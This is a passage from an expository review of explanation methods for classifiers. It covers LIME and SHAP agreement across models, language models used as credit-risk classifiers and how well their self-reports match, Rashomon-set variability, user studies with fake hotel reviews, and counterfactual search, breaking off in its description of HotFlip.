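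The same pattern holds on average over many texts. With every scoring method Lai and colleagues used, the words most important to the support vector machine and the trees were more similar to each other than to those most important to the neural networks. On film-review sentences, the top one or two words by the built-in scores of the trees and the LSTM overlapped less than random picks would. Overlap was not consistently higher when only the few most important words were compared (small $k$).

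LIME usually made different models look more alike than their built-in scores did. Lai and colleagues suggest that this is because LIME depends only on a model's behaviour, not its internal workings. But a method can also raise the overlap between models through biases of its own. LIME's top words for the support vector machine in this review include "the", "be", "and" and "you". More generally, Lai and colleagues found that LIME and SHAP tended to bring the mix of parts of speech among the top words closer to the mix in the whole text, as one would also expect if some of the top words were there by chance.

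Even for the linear model, the built-in list and the LIME list for this review share only five words. LIME can recover a linear model exactly under the right conditions, but those conditions weren't met here. The built-in score ignores how often a word occurs, and "the" occurs four times in the review. The support vector machine also returns only a label, so Lai and colleagues gave LIME 0.999 for one class and 0.001 for the other, which hides how close each altered review was to changing class. The two lists for the trees share nine words, and those for BERT share one. Averaged over texts, the methods, especially LIME and SHAP, agreed least for the neural networks.

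### Text length and shared labels

In most comparisons, longer texts had lower overlap, and the effect grew with $k$. Part of this is because chance overlap falls as texts get longer. Two random sets of $k$ words from a text with $n$ distinct words share $k^2/n$ words on average. With $k = 5$, that is 1.25 words for a sentence of 20 distinct words but only 0.25 for a review of 100. Lai and colleagues correlated length with overlap without subtracting the overlap expected by chance, so their result doesn't show how much more the models differ on long texts. The exceptions were mainly in comparisons of LIME with SHAP, where the correlation was occasionally positive.

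They had also expected two models to share more of their important words when they predicted the same label. The support vector machine and the LSTM generally did so on film-review sentences, but not on restaurant reviews with LIME or on hotel reviews with any method. Sometimes the overlap was lower when the labels matched. This can happen because two models that agree about a complete review may still respond differently once words are missing, and LIME and SHAP scores depend on those responses.

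### Loans, bankruptcies and licences

A table has a fixed set of columns, so text length is no longer a problem. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) used a table of about 396,000 loans from LendingClub, an American peer-to-peer lender. Its 21 columns included the borrower's income, the interest rate and the credit grade. The researchers trained LightGBM, a fast version of boosted trees, on 80% of the loans.

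They also tested three small language models, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models were not trained on the loans, and the prompt included no examples. It listed the name and value of every column and asked for the probability that the borrower would repay in full, with a brief explanation.

LightGBM was the most accurate, with a ROC-AUC of 0.73. ROC-AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen repaid loan a higher probability of repayment than a randomly chosen default, so guessing gives 0.5. Gemma reached 0.67, Llama 0.65 and Qwen 0.61. Combining Gemma with LightGBM gave 0.70, less than LightGBM alone.

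AlMarri and colleagues then computed SHAP values for 250 loans. Each loan took about 440 runs of the model, even with a faster method than Kernel SHAP. The table gives the importance of six of the columns, where a larger number means a larger effect on the prediction:

| Column | LightGBM | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-grade (A1 to G5) | 0.062 | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.004 |
| Grade (A to G) | 0.013 | 0.079 | 0.065 | 0.025 |
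| Annual income | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.014 |
| Interest rate | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.048 | 0.005 |
| Length of loan | 0.023 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 0.018 | 0.044 | 0.021 | 0.005 |

LightGBM relies most on sub-grade, while the language models rely most on grade. These two columns largely repeat each other, since a loan with sub-grade B3 always has grade B, so all four models rely most on the lender's own credit rating. The models differ more substantially on loan length, which LightGBM uses and the language models hardly use.

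A higher interest rate raised LightGBM's predicted chance of repayment but lowered that of all three language models. The language models' response looks more sensible, because lenders charge more for risky loans. A plausible explanation for LightGBM's response is that the grade columns already account for most of the risk, so the trees use the interest rate as a correction, much as the linear classifier used "Gatsby" to correct the count of "great".

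The choice of SHAP version also matters here. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that two standard versions of Shapley values can give contradictory explanations when columns are highly correlated, as in credit scoring. Suppose a model uses only the grade, and the interest rate follows the grade exactly. If the method replaces a hidden grade with one from an unrelated loan, the interest rate gets a score of zero. If it works out the likely grade from the interest rate, each column gets half the credit. AlMarri and colleagues filled hidden columns with values from five typical loans, which is close to the first approach.

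*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to three datasets and four language models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. Besides the loan task, the models had to predict which of 7,027 Polish companies would go bankrupt within a year, and which of 23,001 finance employees in Hong Kong would not renew their licences in the next month. Only 3.9% of the companies went bankrupt, and only 2.1% of the employees did not renew.

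The four models' average ROC-AUC on the three tasks ranged from 0.53 to 0.64. On the licence data, Llama scored 0.44 and Qwen 0.43, which is worse than guessing, although AlMarri and colleagues describe the results as consistently above chance.

The language models' SHAP values agreed with LightGBM's on the direction of a numeric column's effect 55% of the time for bankruptcies, 60% for loans and 58% for licences. Across all models and datasets, they agreed in 108 of 188 comparisons, or 57%, where chance would give 50%.

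They also used Kendall's tau to compare how the two models ranked the columns by importance. Tau is the share of column pairs that the models rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders, so it runs from −1 to 1. The averages were 0.04 for bankruptcies, 0.15 for loans and −0.19 for licences, so the rankings were almost unrelated.

### What disagreement between models shows

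These results don't show that anything is wrong with the explanations of the language models. Suppose that "superb" and "excellent" always occur together in a set of training reviews. One linear classifier gives "superb" a weight of 2 and "excellent" a weight of 0, and another reverses these weights. Their labels match on every training review. For a review that contains both words, the most important word is "superb" for one model and "excellent" for the other, so the overlap at $k=1$ is zero. Both explanations are still exact, because each reports the weights its model uses. The models give different scores to a review that contains only one of the words.

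Agreement does not prove faithfulness either. A method that always highlights the longest words would give every model the same explanation for a given text. The overlap would be 1, but the explanations would not show how any of the models made its prediction.

Leave-one-out, LIME and SHAP (when it works by changing the input) use only a model's outputs, so if their scores for two models differ by more than sampling noise, the models compute different functions. To conclude from such a difference that one explanation is unfaithful, a researcher would first have to show that the two models behave the same way around the input. Similar accuracy or a shared label doesn't show that.

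The models in these studies behave differently. On film-review sentences, BERT's accuracy was 11.4 percentage points higher than the support vector machine's, so the two must have labelled at least 11.4% of the sentences differently. On the licence data, two of the language models ranked employees slightly worse than chance. If their SHAP values had matched those of a good classifier, there would have been reason to doubt the SHAP values.

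An experiment by Chaudhary and colleagues supports this. They fine-tuned a language model with 8 billion parameters on 48,842 census records with 14 columns, and adapted SHAP to measure how much hiding a column changes the model's probabilities for all the possible answers. They then removed columns from the language model's input, in the order given either by its own SHAP scores or by the boosted trees. The language model's confidence fell faster when they followed its own scores, so the trees' ranking described the language model less well, and it would have been a mistake to treat that ranking as a proxy for the truth.

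The two rankings were still fairly similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.65. The language model gave more weight to columns such as occupation and education, while the trees gave more weight to numerical columns such as weekly working hours. The correlation is much higher than in the financial studies, probably in part because both models learned from the same records. But Chaudhary and colleagues scored the two models in different ways, so some of the remaining difference may come from the scoring methods rather than the models.

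Attribution methods can disagree substantially on the same model. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compares SHAP and LIME on a credit-risk model with 17 columns. Their top tens shared eight columns, when about six would be expected by chance. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.43, and LIME's top column ranked eleventh in SHAP. SHAP rankings agreed well across models, with the clearest gap between the neural models and the combined model that used all of them. A comparison between a classical model and a transformer should therefore use the same method, output scale and way of hiding features for both. Otherwise, a difference between methods could be mistaken for a difference between models.

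Disagreement between models can still be a useful warning. In the credit study, AlMarri and colleagues argue that the language models' differences from LightGBM matter for their reliability in regulated finance. That may be right, but the concern is about the models, not the explanations. If a faithful explanation shows that a lender's model hardly uses the length of a loan, the lender has a reason to check the model.

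### Equally accurate copies of one model

Comparing a support vector machine with BERT also raises the question of how much two separately trained BERT models would differ. When many different models perform equally well, researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. A Rashomon set contains all the models whose error is within a small margin of the best one.

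In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French version of RoBERTa, 200 times on the same 8,000 newspaper articles to tell opinion pieces from news. Only the random seed differed between runs. It determined the initial weights of the final classification layers, the order of the articles and which neurons were randomly switched off during training. The 100 most accurate copies scored between 95.4% and 96.6%, too close to call any of them better than another.

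Bogaert and colleagues explained two short news texts with layer-wise relevance propagation and compared the scores across these 100 copies. The correlation was 0.15 for one text and 0.42 for the other, where identical explanations would give 1. For one article, the explanations for two of the copies highlighted punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks, while the explanation for a third highlighted nouns such as "parties", "government" and "European Union". All three copies correctly classified the article as news.

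Two texts are a very small sample, and some of the variation may come from relevance propagation itself, which can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function.

They also trained a logistic regression on 19 features of the language, including the proportions of adjectives, negations and quotation marks. It was less accurate, at 88.9%, but training always led to the same solution and so to the same explanation, which is an advantage of a simple model. The word-by-word highlights were still incomplete, because they couldn't show two of the 19 features, average word length and the variety of the vocabulary, which describe the whole article.

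How much explanations vary depends on the task. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, first trained 200 copies of RoBERTa to separate ten-word sentences containing "John" from the same sentences with "James" instead. They compared 100 copies that got every test sentence right. The explanations were almost identical and put nearly all the relevance on the name.

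Next, they replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" identified the second class. The explanations for that class became less stable, with scores of around 0.7. A method that scores the words in a text can't highlight a missing word, so it has to assign the relevance to other words. Each stability score is the correlation between one copy's explanation and the average of the others, which is higher than the correlation between two single copies. If all the copies vary equally around a common pattern, a score of 0.7 corresponds to a pairwise correlation of roughly 0.5.

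The contrast was largest between two real tasks, sorting scientific abstracts by field and sorting French press articles into news and opinion. Loncour and colleagues think this is because vocabulary separates the classes more clearly in the abstracts. But the two sets of texts also differ in language and length, so the experiment can't isolate the reason.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) distinguish differences in models' predictions from differences in the evidence models use to reach the same prediction, which they call decision-basis multiplicity. For *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, they trained groups of 100 small neural networks on tabular and image data, changing one source of randomness at a time. They then compared the top features of each pair of models that gave an input the same label. On tabular data, changing the initial weights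 generally led to the lowest overlap. They caution that low overlap is not conclusive evidence that two models work by different causal mechanisms. They didn't test language models, so their results support the general point more than any particular figure for transformers.

Even a simple rule leaves room for variation. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, generated 10,000 credit scores from a formula:

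$$\text{score} = 850 + 2.5\,\text{history} - 15\,\text{inquiries} - 4\,\text{delinquencies} - 100\,\text{utilization}$$

Each feature is spread evenly over a range, such as 0 to 10 for inquiries. The true importance of a feature, as the average size of its Shapley value, is therefore its weight times a quarter of its range. For inquiries, this is 15 × 10/4 = 37.5. Li trained five types of model on the scores, all with low error, and computed their SHAP values:

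| Average Shapley value | True formula | Random forest | Support vector machine | Simple neural network | Convolutional network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiries | 37.5 | 35.8 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 37.8 | 41.8 |
| History | 31.25 | 29.6 | 27.7 | 30.5 | 35.4 | 31.4 |
| Utilization | 25 | 24 | 22.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 | 23.7 |
| Delinquencies | 24 | 22.4 | 22.9 | 23.4 | 25.4 | 22.1 |

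Li concludes that we can't tell from the data alone which explanation is true, but the explanations differ only modestly. Every model ranks inquiries first and history second, and only delinquencies and utilization, which are nearly tied in the formula, ever swap places. The recurrent network's 41.8 could accurately describe that network. Suppose the network subtracts 16.7 points per inquiry instead of 15 but is right for an applicant with five inquiries, the average. For applicants with zero to ten inquiries, the error would be at most 9 points on a scale that runs from 504 to 975.

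The disagreement is partly about what "faithful" means. Li uses the word for an explanation close to the true relationships in the data. Jacovi and Goldberg use it for an explanation that is true to the model, and all five explanations could be faithful in that sense.

According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), an explanation can be perfectly faithful and still describe only one model, picked arbitrarily from the Rashomon set of about equally accurate models. American law requires lenders to give a specific reason when they refuse credit. A faithful explanation can tell an applicant why this model refused her, but another equally accurate model might have refused her for a different reason or accepted her. More accurate attribution wouldn't remove that arbitrariness, because it comes from the choice of model.

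### A model's own account of its features

The financial studies also compared each language model's self-report with its SHAP values. This is closer to a test of faithfulness because both concern the same model.

In the three-dataset study, AlMarri and colleagues gave each model one column name at a time and asked whether that column's impact on the classification would be positive, neutral or negative. To get a comparable label from SHAP, they computed the correlation between the column's values and its SHAP values. They labeled the effect positive if the correlation was above 0.1, negative if it was below −0.1, and neutral otherwise.

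The two labels matched for 69 of the 188 combinations of column and model, or 37%. Also asking for a short rationale raised this to 78, or 41%. Guessing evenly among three labels would give about 33%. Gemma did best, averaging 57% when it also gave a rationale, and Qwen did worst, with 29%. Many labels didn't match even for the three most important columns.

AlMarri and colleagues suggest that the answers reflect associations with words in the column names, such as "cash" or "profit", rather than how the model uses the numbers. This fits their question, which mentioned the task but not the model's own predictions. A model could correctly describe how debt usually affects repayment and still handle debt differently in its predictions.

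The word "positive" may also have caused confusion. In the bankruptcy task, the positive class was bankruptcy, so a column with a "positive" impact makes bankruptcy more likely. A model might instead have called a healthy profit "positive" because it was good for the company. AlMarri and colleagues show two cases that fit this pattern, in which Qwen and Mistral called their most important bankruptcy column positive although its SHAP values fell as the column's values rose. The totals are consistent with this confusion. With a rationale, the labels matched for 52% of columns in the loan task, where the positive class was the good outcome, but for 36% in the bankruptcy task and 40% in the licence task.

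The SHAP side of the comparison is imperfect too. AlMarri and colleagues used only four random orders of the columns per explanation, and acknowledge that the SHAP values may change with the background data. A single correlation also misses effects that rise and then fall, so a column that matters a great deal can be labeled "neutral".

In the credit study, all three language models reported that a higher debt-to-income ratio makes repayment less likely. But Gemma's SHAP values suggested that high ratios raised its predicted probability of repayment, so its self-report seems to be wrong. For sub-grade, the self-reports of all three models matched their SHAP values.

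Running Gemma again on an applicant's prompt with only the debt-to-income ratio raised would directly test its answer about that ratio and take little compute. If the predicted probability of repayment goes up, the self-report is wrong for that applicant, regardless of how LightGBM treats the same loan.

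## What people learn from explanations of a linear classifier and of BERT

A rerun like that can show whether an explanation is true of the model, but researchers have to test people to find out whether they learn anything from reading the explanation.

Two experiments used the same 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels. Half are genuine reviews from TripAdvisor, and crowd workers who had not stayed at the hotels wrote the other half. The task is good for testing whether people learn from explanations because people separate fake hotel reviews from genuine ones only slightly better than chance, while a classifier gets almost nine in ten right. If people improve, the explanations are probably the reason. Film reviews would make a worse test, because anyone who can read one knows roughly what a sentiment classifier will answer without an explanation.

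*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) tested whether explanations help people spot fake reviews, while *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people understand the classifier.

### Spotting fakes with highlighted words

Lai and colleagues ran three experiments, each with 480 crowd workers in six groups of 80. Every participant judged 20 reviews that were not in the classifiers' training data, and earned a bonus for each correct answer.

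Most participants first took a tutorial. One version listed guidelines from earlier research, such as that fake reviews focus on things outside the hotel, like a husband or a vacation, while genuine ones describe the room more concretely. Another version had ten example reviews. For each one, participants guessed whether it was fake, then saw the true label, the classifier's label and the ten words that most influenced the classifier. Red words counted towards "fake", green words towards "genuine", and a darker shade meant a larger weight. In the first two experiments the classifier was a linear support vector machine on single words, so the colours came directly from its weights.

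In the first experiment, participants judged the 20 reviews without help. In the second, everyone took the same tutorial, and the groups got different kinds of help while judging.

| Experiment | Tutorial | Help while judging | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | 54.6 |
| 1 | Guidelines | None | 60.4 |
| 1 | Random examples | None | 60.9 |
| 1 | Examples that cover many important words | None | 57.8 |
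| 1 | Examples that repeat important words | None | 57.9 |
| 1 | Guidelines and repeating examples | None | 59.2 |
| 2 | Guidelines and repeating examples | None | 60.4 |
| 2 | Same | Important words in a single colour | 57.8 |
| 2 | Same | Important words in red and green | 70.7 |
| 2 | Same | Red and green, classifier's label | 72.3 |
| 2 | Same | Red and green, label, guidelines | 70.5 |
| 2 | Same | All of these, and the classifier's accuracy | 74.0 |

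The tutorials alone helped a little. Only the guidelines and the random examples did significantly better than no tutorial, and the differences between tutorials are so small that they could be noise. One condition appears in both experiments, and its accuracy differed by 1.2 points between them.

Red and green highlights made the largest difference, about 10 points. Highlights in a single colour didn't help at all, so participants needed to know which way a word counted. But the gain may not mean that participants learned anything. In one example review, seven of the ten highlighted words were red, including "Chicago", "my" and "will", and three were green. Someone who counts the colours gets the classifier's answer, "fake", without learning anything about fake reviews or about the classifier. The classifier, a support vector machine, was right on 86.3% of reviews, so anyone who follows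 its colours will do better than someone who relies on their own judgement.

Participants didn't consistently follow the classifier's predictions. Even the group that saw the predicted labels and read that the classifier was about 86% accurate scored only 74.0%, lower than if they had copied the labels. They must have overruled the classifier on at least about one review in eight.

### Why the linear model helped more than BERT

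The third experiment compared the support vector machine with BERT, which was more accurate at 90.9%. Lai and colleagues highlighted words for BERT using either attention weights, which have no sign and so allow only a single colour, or LIME, which allows red and green. Half the groups took a tutorial with ten examples from the same model and method.

| Source of the highlights | No tutorial (%) | With tutorial (%) |
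|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, weights | 64.1 | 72.8 |
| BERT, LIME | 59.2 | 64.9 |
| BERT, attention | 54.1 | 58.2 |

People did best with the highlights from the less accurate model, with or without a tutorial. All the differences between the three sources of highlights are statistically significant.

The result for attention is weak evidence about BERT, because attention has no colours to show direction. The support vector machine's words, shown in a single colour in the second experiment, gave 57.8%, almost the same as attention's 58.2%. Comparing the support vector machine's weights with LIME is fairer, because both had two colours. The support vector machine led LIME by 4.9 points without a tutorial and 7.9 points with one.

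Lai and colleagues had predicted this order, partly because the important words of a support vector machine vary less from one review to the next than those of a deep network. They didn't test this explanation directly, but it is plausible. A linear classifier gives "Chicago" one weight, so the word is red in every review where it is highlighted. LIME fits a new surrogate for each review, and BERT itself may treat "Chicago" differently depending on the other words, so what a participant learns from one review may not apply to the next.

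Interviews with 16 graduate students before the main experiments support this. Seven of the 12 who studied example reviews then relied on memorised words, and one reasoned that "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive". This strategy works only if a word means the same thing in every review. All 12 were confused about why the model highlighted particular words. It makes sense to highlight "Chicago" because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city instead of specific places, but a highlight can't convey that reason. A participant who memorises the word without the reason would probably misapply it to a review of a New York hotel that mentions Chicago as a comparison.

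Another possible cause is that LIME explained BERT poorly, in which case a better explanation might have helped people more. Lai and colleagues didn't measure how faithful the highlights were, so we can't tell from their experiment whether BERT is hard to explain or LIME explained it badly. Either way, they measured how accurately people did the task with help, which doesn't tell us what people knew about either model.

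### Guessing the classifier's answer and changing it

Arora and colleagues tested what people learn from explanations of two classifiers. They trained a logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which was 87.8% accurate on hotel reviews, and a BERT classifier, which was 89.8% accurate. They then divided 173 crowd workers into seven groups of about 25.

Each participant worked through 20 training reviews. For each one, they first guessed whether the classifier would label it fake or genuine. They then saw the classifier's label and confidence and, unless they were in a control group, the review with the important words highlighted. Next, they had up to three minutes to edit the review to make the classifier less confident. The label, confidence and highlights updated as they typed. In an example from Arora and colleagues, changing "looked nice" to "were nice" lowered the classifier's confidence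 in "fake" by 1.3 percentage points, to 96.8%.

Participants could edit a review only in ways that left the reviewer's experience of the hotel unchanged. For example, they could change "My husband and I" to "We" but could not add that the staff were unfriendly. In effect, they were searching by hand for a counterfactual that kept the review's meaning.

A test review followed every two training reviews and worked the same way, but without highlights. Hase and Bansal had earlier found that none of five explanation methods clearly helped people predict a text classifier's answers on new inputs. Their participants had trouble remembering what they had learned by the time the test began. Mixing training and test reviews was meant to reduce this problem. In the new study, participants made about 7.5 edits per review, so they saw the classifier's answers to about 225 different texts, far more than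 in earlier studies.

For the logistic regression, the highlights showed the model's weights. For BERT, there were four kinds of explanation. The first two were LIME and integrated gradients. The third highlighted words using the weights of a linear "student", a global surrogate that imitates BERT on all reviews. To build it, Arora and colleagues collected 13,700 more hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, had BERT label them, and trained a linear classifier on those labels. The student agreed with BERT on 88.2% of these reviews. The fourth showed the same highlights and a list of 40 cue words, the 20 with the largest weights for each label.

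| Explanation during training | Correct guesses (%) | Confidence drop, training | Confidence drop, test | Test reviews flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression: none | 53.1 | 8.0 | 5.9 | 15.0 |
| Logistic regression: weights | 54.5 | 21.3 | 8.9 | 16.0 |
| BERT: none | 57.1 | 10.7 | 9.2 | 12.4 |
| BERT: LIME | 56.4 | 10.2 | 6.1 | 7.7 |
| BERT: integrated gradients | 56.6 | 16.5 | 10.4 | 13.6 |
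| BERT: weights of the student | 60.5 | 22.6 | 14.9 | 21.3 |
| BERT: student's weights and 40 cue words | 55.7 | 29.9 | 23.6 | 31.6 |

The confidence drops are in percentage points.

### Nobody got better at guessing

No explanation significantly improved the guesses, not even for the logistic regression, whose weights describe the model exactly. The participants seem to have guessed mainly from their own opinion of the review. Unaided people in these studies can tell whether a review is fake 55% to 60% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, they would match its label about 53% to 58% of the time. Six of the seven groups fall in that range.

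The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The estimated gain was 2.3 points from seeing the logistic regression's weights (95% interval −2.1 to 6.7) and 3.4 points from seeing the student's weights (95% interval −2.0 to 8.8). Even with a gain of that size, people would still be far from predicting the classifier's answers reliably.

The group with the cue words flipped the model's answer on 31.6% of the test reviews, compared with 12.4% for BERT's control group, although it was no better at predicting the answer. Predicting the model's answer and changing it require different knowledge. In an additive model, someone who knows only that "boring" counts against a film can predict that adding the word to a review will lower the log-odds. To predict whether the log-odds are above zero, they also need the weights of all the other words in the review, and there are usually many.

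Arora and colleagues similarly argue for the editing task because people may not grasp how all the factors combine, but can learn a few associations and use them. This is a narrower kind of understanding than simulatability. It would help someone who wants to fool a classifier, or to rewrite a genuine review that it wrongly labels as fake, but not someone who has to decide when to trust it.

### What helped people edit

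LIME didn't help people lower BERT's confidence, even during training, when its highlights were on the screen. Confidence fell by 10.2 points with LIME and 10.7 without any explanation. Participants did use the highlights, and the first word they replaced was among the top fifth of highlighted words 67% of the time, more often than with any other explanation. But these edits lowered BERT's confidence less than edits to words highlighted by integrated gradients or the student model.

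On the test reviews, confidence in BERT's answer fell by 6.1 points in the LIME group, less than the 9.2 points in the control group. The estimated difference was −2.9 points, with an interval from −8.6 to 2.8, so this is not good evidence that LIME made people do worse. Integrated gradients helped in training, but its advantage shrank to about a point in the test and was no longer significant.

The student's weights together with the cue words worked far better, with a drop of 23.6 points on the test reviews. After adjusting for participants seeing different test reviews, Arora and colleagues estimate the gain over the control group at 14.3 points (interval 8.7 to 19.9). The most useful explanation of BERT in the experiment was therefore a linear model that agrees with BERT only 88% of the time.

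One reason is probably that the list applies to every review. People can use it to decide which words to add as well as which to remove, whereas highlights can only mark words that are already there. Participants used the list for both, and 18.2% of the words they inserted in the test reviews were cue words, even though they could no longer see the list. The student had also learned from whole reviews like those participants were editing, whereas LIME learns from copies with many words missing.

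### Two weak points in the comparison

Arora and colleagues report that the weights of the logistic regression also helped people in the test phase, by 3.0 points, a gain they call significant at the 0.05 level. Their table gives an estimate of 2.9 points with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 6.0, which includes zero, and marks it as significant only at the 0.1 level. The same applies to the student's weights without the cue words, which had an estimated gain of 5.0 points and an interval from −0.7 to 10.7. The only clear gain in the test phase was in the group that also saw the cue words.

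The other problem is that the logistic regression group saw only highlights on one review at a time, while the best BERT group also got a word list summarizing the whole model. The larger gain therefore doesn't show that people can learn more about BERT than about a logistic regression. Without the list, the gains were 5.0 points for BERT and 2.9 for the logistic regression, too close to tell apart. A list of the logistic regression's largest weights would have been easy to make and would have described that classifier exactly instead of approximately. It would also be useful to give a BERT group the list without the highlights, to see how much the highlights add.

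Comparing drops in confidence between models is risky for the same reason as comparing comprehensiveness. Even without explanations, participants lowered BERT's confidence by 9.2 points and the logistic regression's by 5.9. Comparing explanations of the same model is safer.

The two hotel-review experiments used different measures but found broadly similar results. In both, people benefited while the linear model's highlights were on the screen and kept little of the benefit once they were gone. Lai and colleagues' participants spotted fakes 59% to 60% of the time after the combined tutorial and 71% of the time with red and green highlights. Arora and colleagues' participants lowered the logistic regression's confidence by 21.3 points with highlights and 8.9 points without. In both experiments, LIME explanations of BERT helped less than linear weights.

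### Two weights are manageable, eight are not

If people can't predict a logistic regression's output after 90 minutes with it, an obvious possible reason is that it has too many weights. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) varied the number of weights and kept everything else the same.

Their participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear regression. One version of the model used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and another used eight, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the model's weights, and others saw a black box that returned only a price. The researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave the same price after rounding to the nearest $100,000, so the groups differed only in how the model looked. Of the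 1,250 participants, 252 estimated prices without any model, as a baseline. The others each studied ten apartments. Then, for each of twelve new ones, they guessed the model's price, saw it, and gave their own estimate.

People who saw two weights guessed the price the model would predict much more accurately than the others. People who saw eight weights did worst of the four groups, even worse than those who saw no weights. A repeat experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices, more typical of the US, gave the same result. Comparing the eight-weight group with the others was not part of the original plan, but that group did worst in both experiments.

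Seeing the weights didn't make people use the model better, either. For ordinary apartments, those who saw the two-feature model in full followed the model's prices no more closely than those who saw the eight-feature black box. On average, they would all have been more accurate by accepting the model's price.

Transparency also made a mistake harder to catch. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so it priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. People who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. When they added a note in a later experiment saying that the apartment was unusual, the difference between the groups essentially disappeared.

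This result puts a rough limit on what people can do with an exact explanation, although the model predicted apartment prices rather than labelling text. The price was a sum of eight terms, already too many for people to estimate by eye. A hotel-review classifier has a weight for every word in its vocabulary, and even LIME's usual list of ten words is longer than eight terms. Colours avoid some of the arithmetic, since a person can see that a review is mostly red. This may explain why coloured highlights helped Lai and colleagues' participants while the highlights were on the screen, although the model was much too large to hold in mind.

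### Explanations that people like

People's opinion of an explanation is a poor guide to what they learn from it. In Lai and colleagues' first experiment, 90% of the people who got both guidelines and examples found their tutorial useful, compared with 61% of those who got random examples. Yet the two groups were about equally accurate, at 59.2% and 60.9% respectively, a difference within the noise. Ratings and accuracy did agree in the third experiment, where 85% of participants found the tutorial from the support vector machine useful, compared with 57.5% for BERT with LIME and 47.5% for BERT with attention.

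The clearest mismatch comes from *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024), which tested three detectors, classifiers that estimate whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Two were built on RoBERTa, and one needs no training on labelled examples. The study recruited 36 students with a background in computer science. Each participant saw a detector's decisions on one set of documents, predicted its decisions on a second set, studied explanations for the first set, and then predicted the second set again. Some participants saw SHAP scores, some LIME, and some Anchors, a method that gives a rule such as "if the text contains 'delve', the detector will usually answer 'machine'".

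| Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Rating: "I understand why" (1 to 5) | Rating: "This will help me" (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% | 3.60 | 3.31 |
| Anchors | 69.4% | 69.9% | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% | 3.06 | 2.84 |

Participants rated LIME best on all three questions, but it lowered their accuracy by almost 10 points (p = 0.006). No other method changed accuracy significantly, and the small gains with SHAP and Anchors could easily be due to chance.

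The LIME explanations in this study also described the detectors poorly. To test faithfulness, Schoenegger and colleagues mixed sentences from human and machine texts into one document and checked whether the highest-scored word came from a sentence of the type the detector had named. LIME passed 54.6% of the time, no better than random scores at 56.5%, while SHAP passed 69.2%. Repeated LIME runs on the same document also agreed little more than expected by chance. The study fitted LIME to only 500 or 1,000 altered copies of each document, compared with the software's default of 5,000, so more copies might have given steadier scores.

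If the highlighted words were partly noise, it isn't surprising that people who studied them made worse predictions. The high ratings are harder to explain. Schoenegger and colleagues think the length of the explanations contributed to the mismatch, since LIME showed ten words and SHAP showed a score for every word. A short list is easier to read, and people may mistake ease of reading for understanding.

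The study's sample was small, with 36 people split among three methods, and no control group made its predictions twice without an explanation in between. Part of any change could therefore come from practice or fatigue. But these could affect all three groups, so they can't easily explain why only the LIME group got so much worse.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the same before-and-after design, with both human users and language models as judges, to test explanations that a language model writes about its own answers, which none of these participants read. Other researchers use a language model in place of human readers because studies with people are hard to scale up, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the substitute can bypass the explanation altogether.

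## Counterfactuals: finding a small change that alters the answer

The people who edited hotel reviews to lower a classifier's confidence were searching for counterfactuals by hand and usually didn't find one. A program can try far more edits than a person can in three minutes, but the search is still much harder for text than for a table of numbers.

For a linear model with continuous features, a formula gives the nearest counterfactual. Words are discrete, so for text the formula may return an impossible edit, such as adding "great" 0.78 times. The edited text should also read like something a person might write. If replacing "good" with a random word flips a label, the reader learns little except that the classifier handles nonsensical text poorly.

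The biggest obstacle is the number of possible edits. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, so a sentence of 12 tokens allows about 360,000 ways to replace one token and 60 billion ways to replace two. At a thousand runs of the classifier per second, trying all the two-token replacements would take almost two years. For ordinary text, it is therefore impractical to check that no smaller edit changes the answer, unless the edit already found is only a word or so long.

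### Following gradients or asking a language model

*A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compares five search methods on the same BERT classifier. It uses 1,000 short film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset and 1,000 question–sentence pairs from QNLI, where the classifier decides whether the sentence contains the answer to the question. The comparison uses language models that are now old, but it covers the main families of methods.

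HotFlip (2018) began as an adversarial attack. It uses the gradient of the classifier's output to estimate the effect of a replacement without running the classifier again. If $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the lists of numbers that represent the old and new tokens, and $g_i$ is the gradient at position $i$, the estimated change in the output is

$$(e_b - e_a)\cdot g_i$$

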